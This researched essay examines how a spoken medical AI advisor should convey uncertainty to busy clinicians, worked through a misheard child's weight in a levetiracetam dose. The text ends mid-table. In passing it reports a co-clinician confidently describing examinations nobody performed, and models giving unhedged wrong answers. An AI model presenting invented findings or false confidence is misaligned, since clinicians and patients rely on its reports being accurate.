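# How a real-time voice advisor should express uncertainty to a clinician under time pressure

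## Spoken AI advice to clinicians and why caveats get lost

A voice advisor is an AI system that a clinician consults by speaking and that answers aloud within seconds. Clinicians have always asked colleagues questions this way, across a bed or over a radio, when their hands and eyes were busy with a patient. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now answer such questions too. They are sometimes wrong, so their developers must decide how an answer should express uncertainty. A spoken answer can do this only through its words and the sound of the voice, without the citations, footnotes and confidence labels that a written answer can include. Every hedge (a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" that marks a statement as less than certain) also takes time to say.

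One such product is Voice Mode, which the Miami company OpenEvidence added to its medical search engine in May 2026. The clinician taps an icon, asks a question and hears a short answer drawn from sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cochrane reviews and American cancer guidelines. The clinician can interrupt the answer, or mute the microphone in a noisy room. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, says 860,000 licence-verified US clinicians are on the platform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. The platform handles more than a million questions a day. Those figures cover typed questions too. Three large health systems (Mount Sinai, Sutter Health and Cedars-Sinai) have adopted the platform organisation-wide without a pilot.

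OpenEvidence describes the spoken answers as "shorter and shaped for listening". The clinician can find the transcript, the references and the full written answer in the app once back at a screen, so the company concludes that the standard of verification is the same as for a written answer. That is true for someone who checks before acting, but less so for Ania Bilski, an emergency doctor the company quotes, who needs answers while "gloved, gowned, on the phone or in between patients". A doctor with a syringe in hand may act on the spoken answer before reading the references. The delay matters less for questions that aren't urgent. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that clinicians also talk to Voice Mode on their commute and even in the shower, where they can wait for the references.

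The company's other work on caveats is also designed for readers. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company launched a feature that grades the quality of the medical literature and displays the grade. A reader can take in the grade at a glance, but a listener could use it only if it were read aloud.

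Ambulance crews want voice access for reasons that make the problem worse. *Enhancing prehospital decision-making* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 paramedics and three emergency medical technicians from four agencies in one urban area of the north-eastern United States. The crews wanted to ask for treatment protocols in ordinary speech because blood and fluids on their gloves make a tablet hard to use. They found treating children especially difficult because they see few of them and the doses depend on weight. When they are stuck, they call an emergency doctor, who cannot see the patient and, one paramedic said, can take 20 minutes to reach. An instant spoken answer is attractive compared with that wait, even if it is imperfect. The crews also worried about relying too heavily on such a system and about who would be held responsible if they followed it and made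 a mistake. Because the 20 interviewees did not yet have the tool, their answers can show what crews want, but not how they would behave once they had it.

### From speech to answer

Engineers build voice advisors in two ways. The older design chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Each step adds delay. The language model also receives only text, so if the recogniser writes "80 kg", the model gets no sign that the audio was ambiguous unless the designer also passes on the recogniser's confidence score. The newer design, which OpenEvidence says it uses, is a single speech-to-speech model that takes in audio and produces audio. It can respond faster, and its input includes the speaker's tone and hesitation. But it produces no intermediate text that a second program or a person could check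 before the answer is spoken.

An on-screen transcript does not fully make up for that. *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (Acosta, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that talks a bystander or paramedic through a stroke assessment. A speech-to-speech model from OpenAI responded directly to the audio, while a separate recogniser produced the text that the user saw. In a design like this, the transcript can differ from what the model took from the audio, so a clinician who later checked it might find the right number even though the model had based its answer on the wrong one.

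Voice advisors are also under pressure to respond quickly, and makers compete on speed. Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*, gives a conversational delay of 278 milliseconds for a new healthcare voice system. Careful reasoning takes much longer. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, explain that a single agent cannot currently both reason deeply and keep a conversation flowing, because the reasoning causes pauses, which reduce a patient's trust.

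*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's AI co-clinician, which splits the work between a fast agent called the Talker and a slower one called the Clinical Planner. The Talker listens, watches the video and replies with as little delay as possible. The Planner doesn't have to speak, so it can keep track of symptoms, possible diagnoses and unanswered questions, and send the Talker corrections.

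The trial tested this system in 120 simulated video consultations, with ten junior doctors acting as patients. For comparison, some of the consultations were handled by three primary care doctors, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime or the co-clinician without its Planner. The doctors did best overall. They scored 87% on spotting red flags (signs of a dangerous condition), against 67% for the co-clinician and 20% for GPT-Realtime, but the co-clinician equalled them on triage. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) reports that it matched or beat the doctors in 68 of 140 areas. Without the Planner, it did worse in every domain, and the patient actors noticed that consultations were quicker and left most of the work to a doctor in person.

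Google separately tested answers to clinicians' own questions. Karthikesalingam and colleagues found no critical error in the answers to 97 of 98 primary care queries. This is a strong result for the content of the answers, but it doesn't show what a clinician would take in from hearing them.

The trial's most useful finding for this question is a side observation that the co-clinician's fluency did not track its competence. Shah and colleagues reviewed all its recordings and found that it stayed articulate and professional even while leaving out questions that the condition called for. The human doctors' fluency rose and fell with their confidence about the condition. A colleague who is struggling tends to slow down or stumble, which a listener can notice even without a spoken caveat, but this system gave no such sign. It also sometimes confidently reported findings from examinations that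 nobody had carried out, apparently filling in what the case seemed to suggest.

A newer system has closed much of the gap in skill. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a three-agent version, AMIE (Video), on 100 scenarios, again with patient actors. Clinical evaluators rated it as good as or better than primary care doctors at history-taking, diagnosis, management and examination.

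The Talker and the Planner still divide the work, however. The Talker runs on a minimal computing budget and bases its replies on the Planner's latest conclusions, and the Planner may reason deeply at most once every ten seconds. A fact that comes up just after one of those updates may therefore have no effect on the next reply. Nagda and colleagues reduce this problem by having the Planner work with broad goals that change only occasionally, which suits a consultation of several minutes. But a clinician's question about a dose is answered in one exchange with one number, and any correction may come after the system has spoken that number. The system would then have to interrupt to take it back, whereas a program can correct a written figure before anyone reads it.

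Slower checking can also focus on the wrong thing. In the stroke system of Acosta and colleagues, a reasoning model reviewed the whole conversation at the end, after a spoken notice that this might take a minute. In one published transcript, the system then asked for the patient's sex, which the user had stated at the start. In another case, the user named a diabetes medicine and the system recorded a blood thinner that nobody had mentioned. This error is dangerous in a suspected stroke because taking blood thinners affects whether clot-dissolving treatment is safe.

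### What a listener cannot do

A clinician listening to advice can't skip to the dose and come back to the conditions if there is time, as a reader can. They hear the words in the order and at the pace the system speaks them, so the designer has to choose where the caveat goes, and every position has a drawback. Putting it first delays the dose. Putting it last means it arrives when the clinician has what they wanted and may already be talking to the nurse, and where the product allows interruption, as Voice Mode does, it is the easiest part to cut off. Putting it in the middle separates the drug from the amount.

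A clinician can't reread a spoken answer. An answer about a dose may contain a drug, an amount, a dilution and an infusion time, all of which the clinician has to remember while still listening. A long caveat competes for that memory with the advice it qualifies. Noise from monitors, a crying parent or a colleague calling out a blood pressure can also make the clinician miss a word as important as "not". A mute button keeps that noise out of the microphone but doesn't help the clinician hear the answer.

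Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a safety-testing scheme that treats whether a person understands spoken output and can act on it separately from whether the system recognised that person's speech. The scheme concerns patients, and nobody has tried it yet. The separation seems right for clinicians too, because a system can recognise every word and compute the correct answer, and the doctor can still come away with the wrong number.

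At 150 words a minute, a common speaking pace, a 30-word caveat takes 12 seconds to say. This one is 30 words long: "This answer is for information only and may contain errors. Check the dose against your local guideline and the patient's record, and use your own clinical judgement before giving it." It is a generic disclaimer, meaning a caution that is the same whatever the answer. The answer it follows might be "Levetiracetam, one thousand and eighty milligrams over five minutes", which is nine words and takes under four seconds.

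A twelve-second disclaimer will rarely decide an outcome by itself. But if a clinician asks ten questions during one emergency, the same disclaimer will take up two minutes, and after hearing it twice the clinician has good reason to stop listening when it begins. The clinician may then miss an important caveat in the tenth answer because it comes where the disclaimer usually does.

### A child's seizure and a misheard weight

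That answer about levetiracetam comes from the running example. A doctor in an emergency department is treating a child whose seizure has lasted 15 minutes. Two doses of a benzodiazepine, the usual first treatment, have failed to stop it, and the next treatment is an intravenous infusion of levetiracetam. The doctor, whose hands are occupied, asks for the dose and gives the child's weight as eighteen kilograms, but the system may have registered "eighty".

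The EMSC Improvement Center's *PEAK Status Epilepticus Algorithm*, an American pediatric guideline from August 2025, sets the dose at 60 mg per kilogram over five minutes, with a maximum of 3,000 mg. The dose for an 18 kg child is 1,080 mg. For 80 kg, the calculated dose is 4,800 mg, which the maximum reduces to 3,000 mg. A child who weighs 18 kg and is given that dose would receive about 167 mg per kilogram, or 2.8 times the right dose.

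The maximum limits the size of the error but also makes it harder to notice. A doctor who heard "four thousand eight hundred" might well stop, because no patient gets that much under this guideline, but "three thousand" is an ordinary dose for a big teenager. The word "child" doesn't rule out a weight of 80 kg, since guidelines for children run up to the age of 18 and some adolescents weigh that much. The child's age would help a good deal, because 18 kg is roughly what a five-year-old weighs, but the doctor did not mention it.

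Levetiracetam is one of the safer drugs for such an error, and the EMSC Improvement Center notes that it has relatively few side effects. With phenytoin, another drug on the same page, the same mishearing would turn 360 mg into 1,000 mg, and the guideline warns of low blood pressure and disturbed heart rhythm. If the system instead heard an 80 kg adolescent's weight as 18 kg, the patient would get 1,080 mg of levetiracetam instead of 3,000 mg and the seizure might continue, so an advisor cannot avoid harm by always choosing the smaller number.

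Guidelines also differ. *Status Epilepticus* (2025), the national guideline of Ireland's Health Service Executive, sets 40 mg per kilogram with the same maximum. Urgence HSJ's *Algorithme Status Epilepticus* (2026), a Canadian hospital's flow chart, keeps the dose at 60 mg per kilogram but allows up to 4,500 mg.

| Guideline | Rule for levetiracetam | Answer for 18 kg | Answer for 80 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
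| EMSC Improvement Center (United States) | 60 mg/kg, maximum 3,000 mg | 1,080 mg | 3,000 mg |
| HSE (Ireland) | 40 mg/kg, maximum 3,000 mg | 720 mg | 3,000 mg |
| Urgence HSJ (Canada) | 60 mg/kg, maximum 4,500 mg | 1,080 mg | 4,500 mg |

### Three sources of doubt

An advisor that is "not sure" about this dose could be unsure of quite different things, one of which is what the doctor said. The two weight columns in the table differ only because of the last syllable of a number. Medical knowledge can't settle which weight the doctor said, but the doctor can in a second if the system asks.

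Another source of uncertainty is what the evidence supports. For a child known to weigh 18 kg, the American guideline gives 1,080 mg and the Irish one 720 mg. Both are current, and the HSE cites two randomised trials in children to support the Irish dose. Knowing which protocol the hospital follows would help here, whereas asking the doctor to repeat the weight would not. An advisor could learn the protocol long before anybody has a seizure.

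The remaining doubt concerns this particular child. The HSE tells staff to find out quickly whether the child has an individual emergency care plan and, if so, to follow it rather than the guideline. It also tells them to ask what drugs the child has already had, including at home, at school or in the ambulance, because a child should get no more than two doses of benzodiazepine in total and a third raises the risk that breathing will fail. Staff are also told to ask which anti-seizure medicines the child usually takes. The guideline allows levetiracetam even for a child who takes it regularly, but if the child is already on phenytoin, the EMSC Improvement Center advises using another drug or a smaller loading dose of phenytoin. A voice advisor with no link to the patient's record has none of this information, though a parent in the corridor may have all of it.

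Each doubt calls for different words. The advisor can ask "Eighteen, one-eight?" if it is unsure of the weight, say "Your protocol may use forty per kilo" if the evidence is uncertain, and ask "Is there an emergency plan?" if the doubt is about this particular child. "I'm not completely certain" could refer to any of the three and doesn't tell the doctor what to do next. Adding a citation or a quality grade doesn't solve this, because both describe only the evidence. If the system had registered the weight as 80 kg, it could cite a genuine, current source for its 3,000 mg dose, and the dose would still be wrong for a child who weighs 18 kg.

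In research on these problems, calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so 80% of answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. An advisor could have one without the other. For example, if it announced 90% confidence every time and was right nine times in ten, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help the doctor tell the misheard weight from the nine correct answers.

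Overreliance means following wrong advice, as the doctor would by drawing up 3,000 mg for the smaller child. Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings, including important ones, after getting many that did not matter. To avoid it, the ambulance crews whom Bai and colleagues interviewed suggested using sound only for the most critical problems, such as a wrong dose, and showing the rest on the screen.

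## The case for stating confidence with every answer

Doctors often recognise that a case is beyond them because they feel uneasy. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how uneasy clinicians "perk up", watching the case more closely, and "step back" to think it through or get help. A confidently worded answer from a language model can remove the unease and make the question feel settled, although the clinical doubt is as large as before. Hunton and colleagues call this a "false resolution of uncertainty".

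When a doctor asks a colleague for an answer, the colleague may also raise an eyebrow, ask a question back or disagree. In the seizure example, a colleague who could see a five-year-old on the trolley would probably query a dose of three thousand milligrams. A private exchange with an AI system lacks that check, and Hunton and colleagues add that language models rarely challenge a clinician's reasoning. Clinicians also tend to turn to AI for complex or unfamiliar problems, where they are worst at judging the quality of an answer.

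This is a conceptual paper with no data, and most of its remedies concern training and governance. The only interface it offers as a model is EvidenceGrade, OpenEvidence's feature for grading medical literature. The case for stating confidence with every answer therefore needs a further step, that if assured wording removes a cue to be careful, the advisor should restore one. MIT researchers have a similar aim. Their framework for "humble" medical AI would reveal when a system lacks confidence and prompt the doctor to gather more information (Medical Economics, 2026).

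Models don't reliably signal when their answers may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. The researchers asked each question once in full and once with a key detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, 52% of their answers were wrong, and only 5.7% stated an assumption or noted the gap. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. The researchers had told the models to be accurate and concise, which may have discouraged hedging, but a developer would probably give a voice advisor similar instructions.

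People may also take longer to notice a mistake when the voice sounds confident. *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, a 2021 study of people talking to Amazon's Alexa, reports that Alexa gave wrong answers so definitively that users were slower to realise there was an error. That was an informal observation, but a delay of a few seconds matters more when a nurse is already drawing up the drug.

### Six ways to say it

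The correct answer for the 18 kg child, "Levetiracetam, one thousand and eighty milligrams over five minutes", takes 3.6 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The table uses example wordings to show how much time six kinds of confidence statement would add at the same pace.

| Form | Added words | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Ninety percent confident." | 1.2 seconds |
| Probability word | "Probably" | 0.4 seconds |
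| First-person hedge | "I'm fairly sure." | 1.2 seconds |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's fairly certain." | 1.2 seconds |
| Grade of the evidence | "Evidence grade A." | 1.2 seconds |
| Named reason for doubt | "I may have misheard the weight." | 2.4 seconds |

A percentage lets the doctor weigh the risk of error against the time needed to check. At 70%, it is worth taking three seconds to repeat the weight. Developers can also compare the percentages with how often the answers were right. But the doctor can't tell which sources of error a percentage includes. Suppose the speech recogniser gives a 70% probability that the weight it heard was "eighteen", and the language model gives a 98% probability that its dose is right for a child of that weight. The chance that the dose is right for this child is 0.70 × 0.98, or about 69%. A language model that receives only the text can't include the 70%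 in its calculation, so it would report 98%.

"Sixty-nine percent" would also sound more exact than the estimate is. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, note that people usually take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise, so saying "seventy" would be more honest.

Some direct evidence supports speaking a confidence percentage with every answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) played a system's answers to general-knowledge questions to paid online workers, who accepted or rejected each one. Workers who heard only the answer chose correctly 57.2% of the time. Those who also heard a calibrated figure, such as "I am 37 percent confident", chose correctly 68.1% of the time, though they still accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Adding one sentence of evidence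 from Wikipedia raised accuracy to 75.6%, but those responses averaged 15 seconds. Adding a full passage took 30 to 40 seconds and raised accuracy only to 70.4%.

The researchers chose questions so that the system was right exactly half the time. A medical advisor should be right far more often, so it would state a high percentage almost every time, and the clinician would learn less from hearing it.

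Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, asked 218 people to decide, from an overnight temperature forecast, whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Forecasts delivered mainly by voice led to more risky decisions, which is a reason for caution. But each recording combined a percentage with two temperature ranges and several slowed-down hedges, which was a lot to take in by ear, so the percentage itself may not have caused the riskier decisions.

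A word like "probably" is the quickest way to express confidence because it fits inside the answer. But people disagree about how likely "probably" is, so the clinician can't tell how much doubt there is. In "Probably levetiracetam, one thousand and eighty milligrams", the clinician also can't tell whether the doubt is about the drug or the dose.

A first-person hedge such as "I'm fairly sure" suggests that the speaker may be missing something that somebody else knows, while an impersonal one such as "It's fairly certain" suggests that the facts themselves are unsettled. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people found impersonal statements more trustworthy and first-person ones more agreeable and engaging. For a misheard weight, the first-person form is more accurate, because the doctor knows the weight. The impersonal form suits the disagreement between guidelines, but neither form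 tells the doctor what to check.

OpenEvidence already shows evidence grades on screen. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, an A from EvidenceGrade means the best study designs achievable for the question, or current guidelines with strong recommendations. B means moderate evidence with notable limitations, C covers weaker designs such as expert opinion, and D covers case reports or laboratory work. U means the system can't assign a grade. These grades would help a doctor choosing between two drugs, but a busy listener could easily take "grade A" as a rating of the answer itself, even if the answer used a misheard patient weight.

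Naming the reason takes longest, but only this form gives the doctor something to do, which is to repeat the weight. It doesn't convey how likely the error is, and it works only if the advisor has detected the problem. A general statement of low confidence could cover a problem the advisor can't identify.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides some support for being specific. In the study, 210 people read exchanges in which an AI system placed puzzle pieces on instruction, and said whether they would accept each move. With the system's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves. When the message also described the piece the system had chosen, they accepted 57%, even though they thought it sounded just as confident. The equivalent for the seizure would be adding "for eighteen kilos", which takes 1.2 seconds and lets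 the doctor catch an error the advisor has not noticed.

### Fitting the doubt to the listener

Using one of these forms for everyone would ignore how people normally express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues propose "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty expressed in ways that imitate human habits. They start from the premise that people will treat a conversational system as somewhat human whatever its designers intend. Listeners will therefore interpret its hedges as they would a person's, so the system should use hedges that make sense when heard that way.

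People adjust what they say to what the listener knows and needs. A pharmacist telling a colleague the levetiracetam dose would leave out the hospital's protocol if both knew it, but would mention it to a locum on a first shift. During the seizure, the pharmacist might say only "check the weight" and explain the difference between the guidelines afterwards. Ulmer and colleagues want systems to adjust similarly, using the listener's prior knowledge and feedback from earlier decisions, and to explain why they are uncertain. Most research has attempted something simpler. Of the 53 publications they reviewed, 61% used numerical expressions, and only 19% considered working the doubt naturally into the answer.

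People often hedge out of politeness, particularly towards someone of higher status, and this habit would be harmful in an advisor. A junior nurse who tells a consultant "you might want to check that dose" may be quite sure that it is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues found that language models are also sensitive to status. They had six commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. How often the models expressed uncertainty, and how well it matched their accuracy, varied greatly with the role. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a similar effect in a hospital might mean that a consultant and a student hear different degrees of doubt about the same dose.

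Ulmer and colleagues therefore also ask that a system use similar expressions for similar levels of confidence. The designer can still fit the statement to the listener by letting the situation determine how much the advisor explains, while keeping the meaning of "fairly sure" the same for everyone.

### A fixed phrase for each level

A designer could enforce that consistency with a policy that maps signals of uncertainty to graded hedges, as Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026) suggest for pedestrian navigation in *The Scenic Route to Deception*. When the satellite signal is poor, the system would replace "turn left" with "I think you should turn left here, but my GPS signal is weak", and suggest checking the street sign.

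In their design, a conventional route-finding program calculates the route and attaches data to it, including an uncertainty score. That score, not the language model, determines when the system hedges, and a separate component prevents the model from leaving the hedge out. The designers can then check a log to see which warning the system gave and why.

A dose advisor could work the same way. An ordinary calculator would multiply the weight by the guideline's figure and apply the maximum dose. The advisor would say "Check the weight" if the speech recogniser's score for the weight was low, "Your protocol may differ" if the hospital's protocol was unknown, and "High confidence" otherwise. Testers could play it thousands of noisy recordings and confirm that it said the right phrase each time, which is much harder with a model that generates its own wording for uncertainty.

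Ilyankou and colleagues offer this as a position paper, with no experiment and no finished table of levels and phrases. They also identify a weakness that matters a great deal for the seizure. If the language model misinterprets a request before passing it on, the route-finder may produce an excellent route for the wrong request, and nothing in the data will look unusual. Similarly, if the recogniser wrongly outputs "eighty" with high confidence, the calculator would correctly work out the dose for 80 kg and the advisor would announce "High confidence, three thousand milligrams". They suggest asking the user to confirm ambiguous requests first.

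### Noise, delay and silence

The main objection is that doctors may stop listening to a confidence statement that comes with every answer. If an advisor says "High confidence" 19 times out of 20, the doctor may miss the one "Low confidence", which differs by a single word. Ilyankou and colleagues accept that repeated warnings risk fatigue and that constant hedging may erode trust in reliable answers. Stating confidence also delays the doctor by more than the time it takes to say the words, because a doctor who hears "seventy percent" while treating a seizure has to decide what to do about it.

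Misplaced doubt can also do harm. In one part of the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues added hedges based on the system's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors. When a correct move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. In the seizure case, that would mean rechecking a correct dose while the child kept convulsing.

Supporters can answer the complaint about time by pointing to how short a confidence label is. Saying "high confidence" takes 0.8 seconds, so labeling ten answers in one emergency would add eight seconds, compared with two minutes for repeating the 30-word disclaimer ten times. The label is also short enough to go before the dose, where the doctor can't cut it off by interrupting. Unlike the disclaimer, it changes with the advisor's confidence in each answer.

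Supporters can also point out that people tend to treat an unlabelled answer as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. In a separate test, 25 other people saw full answers in which confident wording always went with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, most used the wording almost perfectly to decide when to rely on the system. No real advisor's wording will match its accuracy that closely, but the result suggests that people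 can learn a consistent scheme quickly.

Labelling only the doubtful answers may make the rest seem safer than they are. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) credits Pennycook and colleagues with finding an "implied truth effect" in research on misinformation. When some items carry a warning, people trust the unmarked ones more because they assume someone has checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The puzzle study gives only weak evidence of the effect in advice from an AI system. With the poorly placed hedges, people accepted 62% of the unhedged wrong moves, against 56% without any hedging, but the difference was not statistically significant. When every hedge was on a wrong move, acceptance of the unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to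 37%.

Labeling every answer with a confidence level also helps because spoken warnings can go unheard. If the advisor warns only occasionally and an alarm drowns out a warning, the doctor can't tell that anything is missing. A doctor who expects a label each time can notice its absence and ask again.

None of this shows that "High confidence" is worth saying. Zhou and colleagues found in their experiment that people relied on plain answers about as much as on those marked as certain, so most of the benefit may come from expressing doubt. They recommend that models express doubt without being asked, and answer plainly only when confident.

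## The case for few, graded warnings

If listeners already take a plain answer as a confident one, an advisor could express doubt only about the answers most likely to be wrong. It would warn rarely, and use stronger words when more is at stake. Most of the evidence for this view comes from pop-up alerts in electronic medical records. For decades, these alerts have warned doctors when an order looks risky, for example because two drugs interact, and researchers have measured how the doctors respond.

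Clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of these alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, which is the share that clinicians dismissed without following the alert's advice. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

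Clinicians also dismiss alerts quickly. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a count from one large academic health system, where pop-ups interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time. That is an average of 4.8 seconds each, enough time for a voice advisor to say 12 words. A doctor can recognise and close a familiar box in that time, but could hardly read about an interaction and look up the patient's kidney function.

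Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, asked 20 junior doctors in Australia what alert fatigue is like. One compared it to whack-a-mole: "You're just getting rid of everything as fast as you can." Many recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest. One read an alert properly the first time but later remembered only that it was irrelevant, not which drugs it named. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but later went back to closing alerts without reading them.

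Khan and Schnipper interviewed people at a Boston hospital, including 15 clinicians who receive the alerts. These clinicians would tolerate false alarms about serious dangers, but they wanted alerts to interrupt them only as much as the danger warranted. Only four of about 444 clinicians answered the first emails, and colleagues suggested the other 11, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views on alerts.

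The interviews also help explain why hospitals have so many alerts. A member of a committee that approves them said the balance leans towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". Hospitals add alerts after safety incidents and seldom retire old ones. An information-systems specialist thought an alert did really well if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The developer of a voice advisor would feel similar pressure to hedge too often, because an unhedged wrong answer may lead to an inquiry and an unnecessary "probably" will not.

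### An override can be the right decision

An override rate counts good and bad dismissals together. One of the Boston clinicians explained that old records often list itching from opioids as an allergy, so an allergy alert appears every time somebody orders an opioid. Doctors are right to dismiss that alert. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the 79.8% figure alone can't show how much harm the overrides do. The reasons doctors enter are little help, because "Will monitor", one of the most common, could describe a real plan or just be the quickest option to click. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

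Researchers rarely define alert fatigue precisely. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues suggest a way to tell fatigue from other causes of wrongly dismissed alerts. A tired doctor would dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate, so if doctors wrongly dismiss one kind far more often than the rest, the cause may be poor design or a misjudged risk. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has validated this measure yet.

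It would also be hard to apply to speech. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed found certain alerts useful even though they closed them at once, because the alerts made them think. A doctor who hears "Check the weight", glances at the child and carries on has responded properly, but a log of the conversation would show no response.

The evidence is therefore strong that clinicians dismiss most alerts, but weaker that they do so because they get too many. Fatigue isn't the only reason to keep warnings few, since each false one takes time even from a doctor who never tires of them.

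### The arithmetic of a hedge

Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It scores each answer for doubt and hedges when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it hedges on 40 of the wrong answers and 190 of the right ones. With a high threshold, it hedges on 30 wrong answers and 19 right ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on wrong answers | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
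| Hedges on right answers | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| All hedges | 230 | 49 |
| Share of hedges that are useful | 17% | 61% |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 1.3% | 2.1% |

Only 17% of the low-threshold advisor's warnings are useful, even though it detects errors reasonably well, flagging 80% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so the 20% of right answers it flags far outnumber the 80% of wrong answers it catches.

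The share of hedges that are useful falls as the advisor improves. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were wrong and detection worked equally well, the low threshold would produce eight hedges on wrong answers and 198 needless ones, so only 4% of the hedges would be useful. A developer who switches to a more accurate model but keeps the old hedging rule may find that doctors, reasonably, take the hedges less seriously.

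The high threshold makes a hedge worth listening to, but it leaves 20 errors unmarked instead of 10. Which advisor prevents more errors depends on how doctors respond. If they checked every hedged answer and every check exposed the error, they would catch 40 errors with the low threshold and 30 with the high one. The low threshold loses this lead if doctors check its hedges less than three-quarters as often as they would check the rarer ones, because three-quarters of 40 is 30. If they checked only 20% of the frequent hedges, roughly the rate at which they accept drug-interaction alerts, they would catch eight errors, whereas checking 90% of the rare hedges would catch 27. Those response rates are assumptions, but they show how a more sensitive advisor could prevent fewer errors.

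The time each check takes also matters. Going from the high threshold to the low one adds 181 hedges, of which 10 are on wrong answers, so doctors make about 17 needless checks for each extra error they find. If a check means repeating the child's weight, which takes three seconds, the 171 needless checks take less than nine minutes, which is well worth it to catch ten wrong doses. If each check means a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, the needless checks take more than 28 hours.

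The threshold for hedging should vary with the question. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *h* the harm that a check would prevent and *c* the harm done by the check, including by delaying treatment. A hedge is worth saying when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, so the threshold for *p* is *c*/*h*. If *h* is 100 times *c*, the advisor should hedge when the chance of error is above 1%. If *h* is only ten times *c*, the threshold rises to 10%. In the seizure example, the advisor should hedge about a doubtful weight at a lower chance of error for phenytoin than for levetiracetam, which is the safer drug. The formula leaves out any effect of a false alarm on how the doctor responds to the next warning, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher.

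Grading the warnings could recover some of the missed errors. If the 49 high-threshold hedges are among the 230 low-threshold ones, the advisor could give those 49 a strong warning and the other 181 a mild one. The strong warnings would still be useful 61% of the time, the mild ones would be useful about 6% of the time, and only 10 errors would go unmarked. This works only if doctors treat the two differently, rather than learning from the 181 mild warnings to ignore all warnings. A mild warning on a screen can be a small icon that the doctor is free to ignore, but a spoken one takes up the doctor's time regardless.

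### AI Consult's green, yellow and red

The best-studied graded warnings from a language model come from Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. Each time an officer moves on from an important field in the notes, such as diagnosis or medications, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

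*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports a test of it in practice. The last column of the table gives the share of visits in which independent doctors found a treatment error, for each colour of the tool's final treatment check.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
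| Green | No concerns | A tick | 34% |
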